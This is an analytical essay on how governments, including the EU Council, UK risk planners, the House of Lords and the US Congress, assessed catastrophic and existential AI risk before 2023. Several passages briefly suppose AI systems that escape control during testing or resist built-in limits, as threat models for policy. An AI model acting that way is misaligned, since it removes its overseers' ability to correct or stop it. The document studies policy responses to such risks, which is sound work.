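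In a May 2022 paper, quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), the Future of Life Institute gave two main reasons for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI systems by default. It argued that developers and their customers could apply the software to new areas much faster than the EU could pass laws, and that European companies should not be solely responsible for the safety of models that others had created. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) also cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that leaving these systems out could stifle innovation.

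In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues generally welcomed the proposed law but thought its eight high-risk areas were too few for a fast-changing technology. They also thought the way officials identified high-risk systems might have to change over time.

Digital-rights groups joined the campaign in October 2022, when ten organisations, including Access Now and Bits of Freedom, signed an open letter described in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). They wanted to divide responsibility according to each company's control and resources, and pointed out that the few developers of general-purpose systems had enormous computing power and some of the world's best researchers.

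Industry associations opposed the French draft in a joint statement, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. The signatories included the technology associations BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, as well as the Czech confederation of industry and Allied for Startups. They wanted the law to focus on high-risk uses. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

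BusinessEurope was right about the logic, since a model that mostly writes recipes has no high-risk purpose. But its objection does not address faults in the model itself that only the developer can repair. The two sides had different companies in mind when they argued about innovation. Exempting developers makes models cheaper to release, while regulating developers may make it easier for firms such as the one in Lyon to comply. Allied for Startups signed the industry statement, so not all representatives of smaller companies thought regulating developers would help.

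Eighteen member states sent comments before the Slovenian draft, but the Council's drafts do not name the governments behind particular changes, so it is harder to tell which governments wanted what. A presidency also has to write a compromise, so the French text does not prove that France itself wanted strict rules. The Czechs probably made agreement easier by postponing the details, because governments that disagreed about how strict the duties should be could all accept the draft.

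### Extreme harm in the drafts

The French text on general-purpose systems does not mention catastrophic or existential harm. Nor do the aims, definitions and risk-management rules of the Czech general approach, which refer to health, safety and fundamental rights. Several provisions could have reached extreme harm anyway:

- The definition of a serious incident included deaths, serious damage to the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A report would come after the harm, however.
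- The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list, taking into account how many people a harm might affect and whether it was reversible. It could only do so within the eight existing areas, and a system that did AI research on its own would not obviously belong in any of them.
- A recital called for built-in limits "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate. This comes closest to the problem of a system that resists control, though the drafters did not explain how a provider could guarantee such limits.

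The Council, however, narrowed the rules on risk management. The Commission had asked providers of high-risk systems to analyse "known and foreseeable" risks, and the Council limited this to those "most likely to occur". Suppose software that balances an electricity grid has two faults. One has a 50 percent chance of injuring ten people, an expected harm of five injuries. The other has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a blackout that injures ten million, an expected harm of 100 injuries. A provider that studied only the most likely risks could ignore the second fault, although its expected harm is 20 times as large. In their chapter for the British government, Beckstead and Ord had argued for considering unlikely risks when the potential harm is severe.

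The Czech draft would have required developers of general-purpose systems to interpret "intended purpose" as any possible high-risk use. A developer would therefore have had to consider whether its model could be used in hiring, which was on the list of high-risk uses, but not necessarily whether it could help someone build a weapon, which was not on the list.

Two exclusions removed much of the Act's remaining coverage. The Council left out military, defence and national-security uses, which include most of the ways AI might accidentally start a war. It also exempted all research and development, so a laboratory could train and test a dangerous model without any duty under the Act until it put the model on the market or into service. This second exemption makes less sense for a system that might escape control during testing than for a product such as a toy, which is unlikely to hurt the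 public before it leaves the workshop.

### What was on paper when ChatGPT appeared

The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Czech text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after. Its rules for general-purpose systems had not changed since late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, so they were not a reaction to ChatGPT.

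The draft Act partly fitted ChatGPT. The Council's definition of AI mentioned generative systems, and its definition of a general-purpose system included "question answering". The duty to tell people that they were talking to a machine had been in the proposal since 2021. But any further duties for OpenAI depended on whether it validly excluded high-risk uses, and nobody had yet written the detailed rules.

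The European Parliament did not settle its position until 2023, when it proposed a separate article for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Council of the EU then had to negotiate with Parliament over that article and its own.

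## Catastrophic AI risk enters official planning, 2017–2022

In the draft AI Act, the Council of the EU asked companies to study only the risks "most likely to occur". British emergency planners applied a similar test to national risks, and they did not score AI as a danger in their 2020 public register. But in September 2021 the British government wrote that it took the long-term risk from AGI seriously, and by the end of 2022 US law required an assessment of threats that could cause human extinction.

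### How officials score a national risk

Every two years the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, oversees a classified National Security Risk Assessment. It then publishes a shorter version for the public, such as the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2020). Officials produced the assessment behind that edition in five steps:

1. A department picks a danger in its field that could plausibly occur within two years and cause significant harm.
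2. It writes a "reasonable worst case scenario", the worst plausible version once it has discounted highly unlikely variations.
3. It estimates the chance of that scenario in the next year. For accidents and natural hazards it uses data, models and expert judgement. For attacks it weighs the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability.
4. It scores the harm from 0 to 5 in seven areas, such as human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combines the scores into one.
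5. Independent experts and chief scientific advisers challenge the result, and the Cabinet Office places the risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact.

Each column of the register's logarithmic likelihood scale covers chances about five times as high as the column before. The register's guide to deaths rises in similar steps, from at most 8 at the lowest level to more than 1,000 at the highest.

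### An imaginary disaster that never reaches the grid

Suppose officials in 2020 compare two dangers. One is a river flood, with a 4 percent chance each year of killing 100 people. The other is loss of control over a very capable AI system. Experts tell the officials that nobody will build such a system for ten years, and that every year after that will carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people in Britain. The expected number of deaths depends heavily on how far ahead the officials look:

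| Period | Flood | AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 | 0 |
| 5 years | 20 | 0 |
| 15 years | 60 | About 50,000 |
| 30 years | 120 | About 200,000 |

The AI disaster is excluded at the first step because it cannot happen within two years. Even if experts thought it could happen next year, officials would probably assess it badly. They might discount it as a highly unlikely variation and score something milder, such as a software fault that closes a few hospitals. They would have no past cases for estimating its likelihood. Because the scale has a top level, a disaster that killed 10 million people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 1,500.

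Hilton argued in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, that reasonable worst-case scenarios and capped scales downplay high-impact risks. He added that planners had based their worst case for influenza on what was "challenging yet reasonable to plan for", not only on how bad a pandemic could be.

Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment, defended the short window by saying that officials know much more about the next two years than about later ones. The register also serves practical users such as local councils, which can buy flood barriers but can do nothing about AGI. These are good reasons to keep AGI out of a handbook for emergency services. But Hargreaves also called the classified assessment the starting point for all of the government's preparedness work, and only the risks in it had a lead department that had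 to plan for them.

### AI in the 2020 register

AI was not among the 38 entries on the 2020 grid. Officials mentioned it in a separate, unscored section on long-term trends. They wrote that AI and quantum technologies would bring "shifts in how our economy functions" and in how people work, and that much of this change might be beneficial. The passage did not mention the possibility that AI might escape human control.

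The public grid was a simplified version of the classified 2019 assessment, which contained about 130 risks. Officials had grouped these for publication, partly because some were sensitive, so AI may have had an unpublished entry.

### The National AI Strategy of September 2021

Nine months later the government published a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). It had three pillars:

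- invest in the skills, data, computing power and finance that AI developers need;
- help every sector and region benefit from AI;
- govern AI in a way that encourages innovation and protects the public.

Under the third pillar, the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring to the UK and the world.

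Officials explained their reasoning in an earlier passage. They noted that since the 1950s people had repeatedly promised AI breakthroughs that stayed "about 20 years away", and that AGI might seem like science fiction. But they wrote that concern about non-aligned systems was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", and cited Dafoe and Russell's 2016 reply to Etzioni. Although the government would focus first on existing systems, it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

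The White House committee of 2016 had concluded that such concerns should have little impact on policy. The British government gave no date or probability for AGI, so it assessed the risk less fully than the Americans had, but it promised to do more about it. These are all the promises it made on AI safety and security in that part of the strategy and the accompanying list of actions:

| Promise | Who would do it | Deadline |
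|---|---|---|
| Accurately assess long-term AI safety and risks, including the government's own technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure | Office for AI, coordinating other departments | None |
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning on AI safety | Not named | 6 months |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and more quickly | Not named | None |
| Learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | Government, with defence and security bodies and leading researchers | 12 months or later |
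| Consider both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Central government and the security services | None |
| Use powers over foreign investment against a few potentially worrying actors | Government | 12 months or later |
| Review the approach to emerging technologies | Drafters of a planned National Resilience Strategy | None |
| Explain how the armed forces will develop and use AI | Ministry of Defence | 3 months |
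| Support safety through research on AI theory | A new national research programme | 12 months or later |
| Update guidance on AI ethics and safety for public bodies | Government and the Alan Turing Institute | 12 months or later |

This was a real commitment, and the first promise gave an office responsibility for the long-term question, a responsibility the bodies set up in 2018 had lacked. But the government attached no budget to these safety promises, although it had spent more than £2.3 billion on AI since 2014. The wording also varied between the two lists of actions. In one, the government would learn how to "anticipate and prevent" catastrophic risks. In the other, it would work out what the public sector could do to "safely advance AI and mitigate" them, which puts progress in AI first and accepts that some risk will remain.

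The government did not name the author of the AGI passage. It credited the AI Council, its panel of outside advisers, with a central role in gathering evidence for the whole strategy. The council had called for such a strategy that January. Researchers on catastrophic risk were also lobbying the government at the time. *'Three Lines of Defence' in UK Risk Management* (2021), a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed unaligned general AI among the extreme risks Britain should manage better. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a briefing from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, grouped AI with pandemics. These groups could plausibly have influenced the passage, but their lobbying does not show that they wrote any of it.

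By the end of 2022 the government had mostly delivered on its nearer-term promises, though often late. The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy and a policy on safe and responsible use in June 2022, about six months after the deadline. The resilience strategy came out that December as a "framework". A white paper on regulating AI was due in early 2022, but the government published only a short policy paper that July and the full version in March 2023. It had published no assessment of long-term AI risk by then, so outsiders could not tell whether the Office for AI had made one.

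### The Lords inquiry into extreme risks

The House of Lords set up a committee on risk assessment in October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, with Lord Arbuthnot as chair. Its members included Lord Rees, an astronomer who had co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI. The committee heard 85 witnesses and took evidence on AI as one of several case studies. It published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, on 3 December 2021.

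The pandemic had tested the government's method. In the 2017 register, officials had allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only up to 100 from an emerging disease such as a new coronavirus. By 18 November 2021, doctors had recorded COVID-19 as a cause of 166,730 deaths in the UK. The register's figures were planning scenarios, not forecasts, but people had based their preparations on them. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, described the attention to influenza as "monomaniacal". This is discouraging for AI, because planners had records of earlier coronavirus outbreaks but will have nothing similar for the first loss of control over a very capable system.

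Several witnesses criticised parts of the method that matter for AI:

- **The window.** Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."
- **The speed of change.** A team at the Alan Turing Institute wanted officials to record a risk's "velocity", since an unlikely danger can quickly become a likely one, particularly in technology.
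- **The averaging.** John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, thought it was not meaningful to average the impact scores across different areas. A disaster that killed thousands of people but left trade and public services intact could get a middling score.
- **The weight on likelihood.** Piers Millett, a biosecurity expert, warned that people get caught up in the likelihood of a risk and forget that some very unlikely ones would do too much damage to set aside.

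In *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, Whittlestone and Hobson also explained how they classified extreme risks, including catastrophic and existential ones. The committee used a broader definition that included less severe risks. Under that definition, a risk was extreme if it would do widespread damage to society and keep the government from achieving its strategic objectives, and regional disasters could qualify.

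The committee itself concluded that the two-year window was unsuitable for unlikely or slow-moving dangers. It wanted officials to assess risks over five years and update the assessment annually. They would also carry out a 15-year assessment of the most significant risks and of those that were chronic, unlikely or hard to predict in timing. The imaginary AI disaster would fall outside the five-year window but within the 15-year one. The committee also wanted officials to compare a risk's impact with the country's vulnerability to it, as well as with its likelihood. This would suit advanced AI particularly well, because officials could assess how badly prepared the country was without first agreeing on when AGI would arrive.

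A reasonable objection to adding more risks is that a longer list is less useful for setting priorities. Lord Ricketts, another witness, said that a register with 38 entries already gave little guidance on priorities, and the committee thought the classified assessment was too long to be useful. If every danger with a tiny probability and enormous stakes qualified, the list would have no clear limit. The committee partly met this objection by organising preparation around shared consequences, such as the loss of electricity, whatever their cause. This approach would work if an AI system disabled the power grid, but it would help much less with a system that people could not switch off, which would require technical research done in advance.

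The government replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Ministers agreed with the report's "spirit", accepted many of its recommendations and rejected two. They were already reviewing the assessment method with help from the Royal Academy of Engineering, and they promised to study how long-term trends such as ageing, climate change and digital technology might create new risks. These improvements to the process could have helped the government assess AI risk, but ministers did not commit to studying AGI.

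The inquiry's connection to AGI became clearer more than a year after the report. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one committee member, Clement-Jones, said the committee had found risk assessment and planning inadequate for "generational risks", and he named climate change and AGI.

The UK's risk registers gradually came to include AI. The August 2023 edition assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years, though attacks still over only two, and treated AI as a chronic risk. Officials wrote that AI posed "a range of potential risks" and that its transformative impact was uncertain, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*. An MP later asked whether the next edition would include scenarios for loss of control over AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, answered that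 the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department had its own register of AI risks. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers slower dangers, has an entry on the use and capability of AI, alongside entries on cyber security and dependence on digital platforms.

### Finnish money and American intelligence

Outside Britain, the Finnish foreign ministry was an early sponsor of work on the subject. It funded *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, published in early 2017 by a group of researchers that included Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had briefed British MPs the year before. The report discussed AI alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Its three main recommendations were to develop rules for geoengineering research, hold international exercises for engineered pandemics, and build more support for reducing existential risk in general.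 None was specifically about AI, which fits Cotton-Barratt's advice to the MPs that it was too early for definitive answers. Funding the report was a small step by the ministry, and the judgements in it were the researchers' own.

The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, publishes a *Global Trends* study every four years. *Global Trends 2040*, written by officials themselves and released in spring 2021, listed "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war in a short passage on existential threats. The analysts assessed the four dangers together. They considered such events improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but thought that identifying them early could make countries more resilient. The council stated that the study did not represent US policy.

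### The UN and the OECD

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, published *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021, the same month as Britain's AI strategy. *Our Common Agenda* called for better efforts to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and proposed that the UN report on global risks every five years. It discussed AI mainly as part of a proposed agreement on digital technology, under which countries would regulate AI in line with shared values. Member states had not yet agreed to these proposals.

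OECD staff were working on a project about emerging existential risks, and on 20 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they held a closed workshop on future AI. The eleven outside experts included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI and two researchers from DeepMind. They agreed that AI could produce "critical risks, including potential existential risks", and that governments should pay attention before those risks grew.

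The experts expected an important step towards AGI when developers combined large language models with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards desirable actions, and let the systems act in the world, for instance on the internet. No robust method existed for keeping such systems aligned with what users or society wanted. The experts also thought AI might replace programmers before low-paid workers, the reverse of what Frey and Osborne had predicted in 2013.

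Most of the experts worked at AI laboratories or for groups concerned with long-term risk, so their agreement is less impressive than it first appears. Beckstead and Ord had criticised the 2009 meeting of AI researchers for leaving out everyone who was worried, and the OECD's workshop largely left out people who weren't. The staff acknowledged this, describing the workshop as a first discussion among people who focused on long-term risks and promising to consult more widely. The experts said there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are". The member governments had made no judgement of their own, but the OECD had assigned some of its staff to look into the question.

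### The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress went furthest in writing catastrophic risk into law. In 2022 Senators Gary Peters, who had attended the Senate's 2016 AI hearing, and Rob Portman introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It passed as part of the annual defence act, which President Biden signed on 23 December. It defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate a risk assessment within a year and another every ten years.

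The American assessment had to include expert estimates for the next 30 years and list even very unlikely threats. British officials had looked two years ahead and discounted highly unlikely variations. The hypothetical AI disaster has no chance of happening within two years but about a 2 percent chance over 30 years, so American officials would have to include it.

Congress listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from "emerging technologies". It did not name AI, but AI clearly falls under the last heading, much as it had in the nanotechnology act of 2003. The newer duty was much stronger because officials had to produce a report by a fixed date, not just consider the subject. The act therefore counts as action on catastrophic risk, although by the end of 2022 nobody had yet assessed AI's share of that risk.

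### Downing Street's statement of May 2023

On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement, Downing Street reported that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The Guardian reported that the prime minister's office had acknowledged the existential risk from AI for the first time. This may be true of the prime minister's office, but later retellings made it the first acknowledgement by any government. That is wrong, because officials had published at least eight relevant texts before 2023:

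| Date | Text | Whose judgement | Level reached on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White House report on AI | Federal officials | Assessment: extinction possible at worst, little weight in policy |
| Early 2017 | Report on existential risk diplomacy | Researchers funded by Finland | Mention, through a report the ministry paid for |
| Spring 2021 | *Global Trends 2040* | US intelligence analysts | Mention, with a rough assessment |
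| September 2021 | *Our Common Agenda* | UN secretary-general | Mention of existential risk, but only in general |
| September 2021 | National AI Strategy | UK government | Commitment |
| December 2021 | *Preparing for Extreme Risks* | House of Lords committee on the method, witnesses on AI | Mention |
| October 2022 | Workshop summary | Outside experts invited by the OECD | Mention, with staff assigned to the wider subject |
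| December 2022 | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | US Congress | Action on catastrophic risk, without naming AI |

The British government had already used the word "existential" in its AI white paper of March 2023, which gave existential risks from AGI as an example of an unlikely danger with a high impact. In May, the prime minister's own office used the word for the first time, in a statement made jointly with the heads of the three companies trying to build the most capable systems. This gave the risk more prominence than it had received twenty months earlier, when the warning appeared on page 60 of a technology strategy. But the statement only recorded that the participants had discussed such threats, and it promised less on them than the strategy had.

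## Why governments framed AI as competitiveness and ethics

Before 2023, governments writing about AI mostly discussed growth, skills, privacy and bias. Only a few official texts touched on extreme risks, such as machines escaping human control. There are several plausible explanations: reassurance from experts, rivalry between countries, pressure from companies, the division of work between departments, attention to harms that had already happened, and the modest requests of people worried about advanced AI. These can all be partly true, but each would lead us to expect different evidence in the documents.

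### What researchers counted

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) labelled the topics and frames in 63 documents, about 2,300 pages, that the US government had listed as its key AI texts from 2016 to 2020. A frame here is the kind of problem or opportunity officials took AI to be. Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4, with no clear leader in the other 7. Ethics came up in 57 documents, but more often in introductions or mission statements than in detailed proposals. The problem officials raised most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits.

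*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) studied 112 ethics documents from 25 countries, 54 of them by governments and intergovernmental bodies. Two readers scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was missing, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a real discussion. AGI and existential threats were among the six lowest-scoring topics.

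Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, read 49 policy documents from the EU and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018. She found that they gave AI two purposes, economic growth and solving social problems such as disease and climate change, with hardly any discussion of whether the two might conflict. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, uses the same documents. Because the collection includes documents from think tanks and consultancies and leaves out pure ethics guidelines, it is better evidence of the policy debate than of official positions.

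These studies have limits. Schiff labelled all 63 documents himself, and his sample leaves out congressional hearings, where OpenAI's Greg Brockman had talked about AGI. Zhumadilov notes in *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* that researchers still dispute how to measure frames. We also can't tell from counting passages why officials wrote them, so we have to compare the explanations with what governments did.

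### Experts said AGI was decades away

Officials without a background in computer science had good reason to listen to computer scientists. In 2016 the field's main scientific society said most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and the Stanford panel saw no imminent threat. A minister would have struggled to justify overruling them on the basis of a philosopher's book.

If this was the main reason, we would expect officials who discussed AGI to have set it aside as distant or doubtful, and they mostly did. The White House committee reasoned this way in 2016, and Schiff and colleagues found that even the documents that discussed AGI and existential threats largely called them uncertain or unrealistic, and so not a current priority.

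Officials were selective about which experts they followed. British MPs heard that surveyed AI researchers saw perhaps a 10 percent chance of human-level AI in the 2020s, but left the figure out of their report. Officials also sometimes called for action despite uncertainty. Estimates of how many jobs automation put at risk varied widely, yet in December 2016 the White House wrote that "aggressive policy action" would be needed to help the people who lost out, a stronger call than any it had made on superintelligence.

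The jobs forecasts were for a nearer date, which gave governments some reason to pay more attention to them than to AGI. That didn't justify treating a 10 percent chance of AGI as zero. Expert opinion explains why AGI was a low priority, but not why most governments never discussed it.

### Rivalry between countries

A government that fears another country will dominate a technology is unlikely to look for reasons to slow down. Ulnicane points out that this is an old pattern. The United States invested heavily when it feared a Soviet lead in space technology in the late 1950s and a Japanese lead in the 1980s. European technology policy grew out of similar worries about the United States, then Japan, and more recently China.

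If this account is right, officials would have treated delay as the main danger and regulation as a handicap, and many did. In 2018 the European Commission warned that European industry "cannot miss the train". A British parliamentary group repeated an estimate that AI would add £140 billion to the economy by 2034, and a House of Lords report included the claim that regulating AI could make British industry less competitive. On regulation, the main exception was the Commission, which presented Europe's ethical and legal rules as an advantage.

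The economist Paul Krugman has argued that countries do not compete the way companies do, and that they can gain from each other's advances. If he is right, some of this fear was mistaken, though it could still have influenced policy.

Rivalry explains what governments emphasised well but what they neglected poorly, because spending a few million on research into controlling AI would not have slowed anyone down. Britain's 2021 strategy aimed to make the country an AI superpower and also promised to assess the long-term risk from AGI. The American armed forces, which had the most direct reason to worry about rivals, had stricter safety rules than civilian agencies, and Schiff found defence and intelligence bodies unusually active on ethics. Competition can encourage some kinds of safety, because an unreliable weapon endangers the army that owns it.

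### Companies and voluntary ethics

The large technology companies had much of the expertise and sat on many of the panels. They found principles they interpreted themselves easier to accept than laws that courts enforced. Ulnicane and colleagues cite critics who suspected that ethics guidelines served those who wanted to avoid or delay binding rules.

The ethics documents fit this suspicion quite well. More than half of those from the public sector discussed in some detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with about one in five from companies. Company documents covered an average of 12 of the 25 topics, and public-sector documents 16.6. Some of the gap may be due to length, since the average company document had 14 pages and the average public one 39. Companies also gave relatively high priority to problems they could claim to fix by better engineering, such as biased algorithms.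 Roxana Radu's study of national AI strategies found that governments tended to trust companies to regulate themselves through voluntary guidelines, although scepticism was emerging, according to Ulnicane and colleagues.

This helps explain why governments chose ethics over law, but it is much less clear that it explains why they left out AGI. A voluntary principle on AGI would have placed no burden on most companies. Industry was also divided on the subject, with the US Chamber of Commerce dismissing fears of rogue AI while OpenAI brought up AGI in Congress. The best evidence that industry kept advanced AI out of an official text is Thomas Metzinger's account of how the EU expert group dropped his red lines, but it comes from one disappointed participant.

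### Problems that already had a department

Governments act through departments, each with its own laws, budget and staff. A new problem is easy to deal with if it resembles one that a department already handles, but otherwise no department may be responsible for it. We therefore expect broad concerns to narrow as they pass from government-wide statements to particular agencies.

Schiff found signs of this, though he offered it only as a possible explanation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could easily take on the safety and cybersecurity of driverless cars, because it already regulated vehicles. It had no tools for dealing with widespread inequality. Four familiar remedies made up 53 percent of all the solutions he recorded:

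- cooperation, mostly between government and industry
- research and the adoption of AI
- access to data
- training skilled workers

This explanation fits the record on advanced AI better than the others. The US budget office excluded general AI from its 2020 guidance without assigning it to anyone else, and British emergency planners considered only dangers that could occur within two years. Governments did more where a suitable office existed. Britain promised to assess long-term AI risk and gave the Office for AI the task in the same strategy, and Congress assigned its assessment of catastrophic risks to officials who already planned for disasters.

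But governments choose what their departments do. Britain created three AI bodies around 2018 and could have told any of them to study AGI. Ministers did not, presumably because experts had reassured them and they were hoping for growth, so this explanation is incomplete without the others.

### Harms that already had victims

A government can reasonably claim to be doing its job if it helps a woman whose application was rejected by biased hiring software before it helps someone who might die in 2045 because people lost control of an AI system. Unlike the possible future victim, the woman can complain, sue and show a court the evidence.

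But official documents rarely cite real cases, as we would expect them to if visible harm had set the agenda. Only 10 of Schiff's 63 documents mention even one protest, scandal or disaster, although journalists had reported wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes. The public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appear either. Misinformation and psychological harm were already real problems, yet they were among the least discussed topics in the 112 ethics documents, along with AGI.

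Visible harms had more influence on binding rules. Chinese regulators protected food-delivery riders after journalists and academics documented their schedules, and the European Commission put recruitment software on its high-risk list. Lawmakers have to justify imposing duties and fines, which is easier when there are known victims.

Bias and privacy had another advantage in that people thought engineers could fix them. Schiff suggests that this is why they produced more concrete proposals than inequality did. Even so, the US standards agency reported in 2019 that although there was broad agreement that technical standards should reflect ethics, it was not clear that a "sufficient scientific and technical basis" existed for writing them. There was even less basis for a standard on how to control AI more intelligent than humans.

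### What the worried experts asked for

Politicians usually adopt policies that someone else has worked out, and before 2021 few people concerned about advanced AI proposed legislation. Bostrom sent the White House a list of research topics, Owen Cotton-Barratt told MPs that it was too early to answer many of the long-term questions, and Brockman told Congress that existing agencies were enough.

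In a mild example from New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson (2020) warned about cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted pandemics in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, but called concerns about AGI "not particularly pressing now". They asked policymakers to at least agree on when they would start thinking about AGI and what signals would make them start sooner.

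If governments simply responded to demand, they would have gone further when advocates asked for more, and the evidence for this is mixed. The Future of Life Institute pressed the EU in 2021 to cover general-purpose AI, and a Council draft did so nine months later, although other groups and governments also had input. But when Bostrom's institute asked British MPs for regulatory bodies in 2016, the MPs left out that part of its request. Governments also set no specific budget for most of the research that advocates requested. Modest requests therefore help explain why there were no laws on AGI, but not why there was so little money for studying it.

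### The view that the early focus was right

Some critics think governments were right to prioritize competitiveness and ethics over advanced AI risk, and that the mistake came later, when leaders began talking about extinction.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) set out the critics' case that governments have limited attention and money, which they could spend on existing problems such as the power of the largest technology companies, society's dependence on those companies' infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons of machines with people, and few papers that considered politics, infrastructure or the position of the companies.

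This is a fair warning to officials, who need evidence that a danger is plausible before they spend much on it. It is weaker as evidence that the danger is not real, since a risk can be real even if many papers about it are poor. The reviewers searched for papers with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", so they could easily have missed an engineering paper on reward hacking. They also searched only two academic databases, though they acknowledged that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries.

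Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, makes a more pointed version of this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In the 1950s, tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies found a better method in talking about enormous future dangers, which makes present ones look small and makes only the companies seem able to control the technology. He notes that executives who called for a pause in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, did not pause. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary American rules.

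He is wrong to claim that US government documents, for example from 2016, never mention societal collapse among AI's risks. The most important one, the White House report of October 2016, described a scenario in which people could end up "extinct at worst", and MIRI reproduced the passage within days. One could defend a narrower claim, since the committee presented this as other people's dystopian vision and based no recommendation on it. His claim that "AI risks" used to mean only proven risks is also too strong, because the job losses that governments worried about were forecasts.

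Evidence from before 2023 counts against his main argument, which does not depend on that sentence. Existential risk did become much more prominent in 2023, just as companies faced binding rules, and a company may well prefer debating distant risks to being inspected soon. But when the EU considered duties for developers of general-purpose AI, the Future of Life Institute supported them and business associations opposed the French draft. A California bill that Bareis and colleagues cite as an example of existential-risk thinking would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. Companies that wanted a harmless distraction would be unlikely to have chosen these proposals.

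Some executives may still have used the subject cynically. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement is unlikely and suggests, more plausibly, that they noticed the story was working. But he gives no direct evidence of their motives, and the order of events in 2023 is not enough to establish them.

Governments could also put things off without companies distracting them. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) said that the administration had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and that a key phrase was "more research is needed", which is almost exactly what the tobacco companies answered.

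### Whether governments lost years

Governments should be judged by what they could have done with the knowledge they had. The opposite criticism, that they wasted the six years between the White House report and ChatGPT, benefits from hindsight, because the same caution would look sensible if language models had stopped improving in 2019.

There were specific proposals. *A policy professional’s perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of notes from 2019 that appeared online in 2022, borrows measures from British nuclear safety. ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power.) The writer added comments before publishing, and had become less sure of several ideas:

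| Proposal in 2019 | The writer's view in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Look at least 20 years ahead when assessing catastrophic risks | No change noted |
| Set up an independent regulator with technical experts and broad safety goals | No change noted |
| Share reports of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, as nuclear operators do with incidents | Nice to have, but no great need |
| Pay for research on AI safety and ethics | Very cautious, since public money might also make AI more capable |
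| Require security clearances at laboratories such as DeepMind | Very cautious and unsure |
| Make a particular person responsible for extreme AI risk | Not sure |

The British government could have afforded to fund the field. The writer estimated that £3 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the British research councils' £3 billion annual budget, could have paid for all the technical research then under way. Six years of that would have cost £18 million, less than 1 percent of what the government said in 2021 it had spent on AI since 2014.

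The lack of consensus among experts was a bigger obstacle. The writer admitted in 2019 that, without it, it was unclear whether a government should officially recognise the risk at all. By 2022 the writer thought explicit recognition was unnecessary, as long as new rules would still work if extreme risks became possible. Cotton-Barratt had given MPs much the same advice in 2016.

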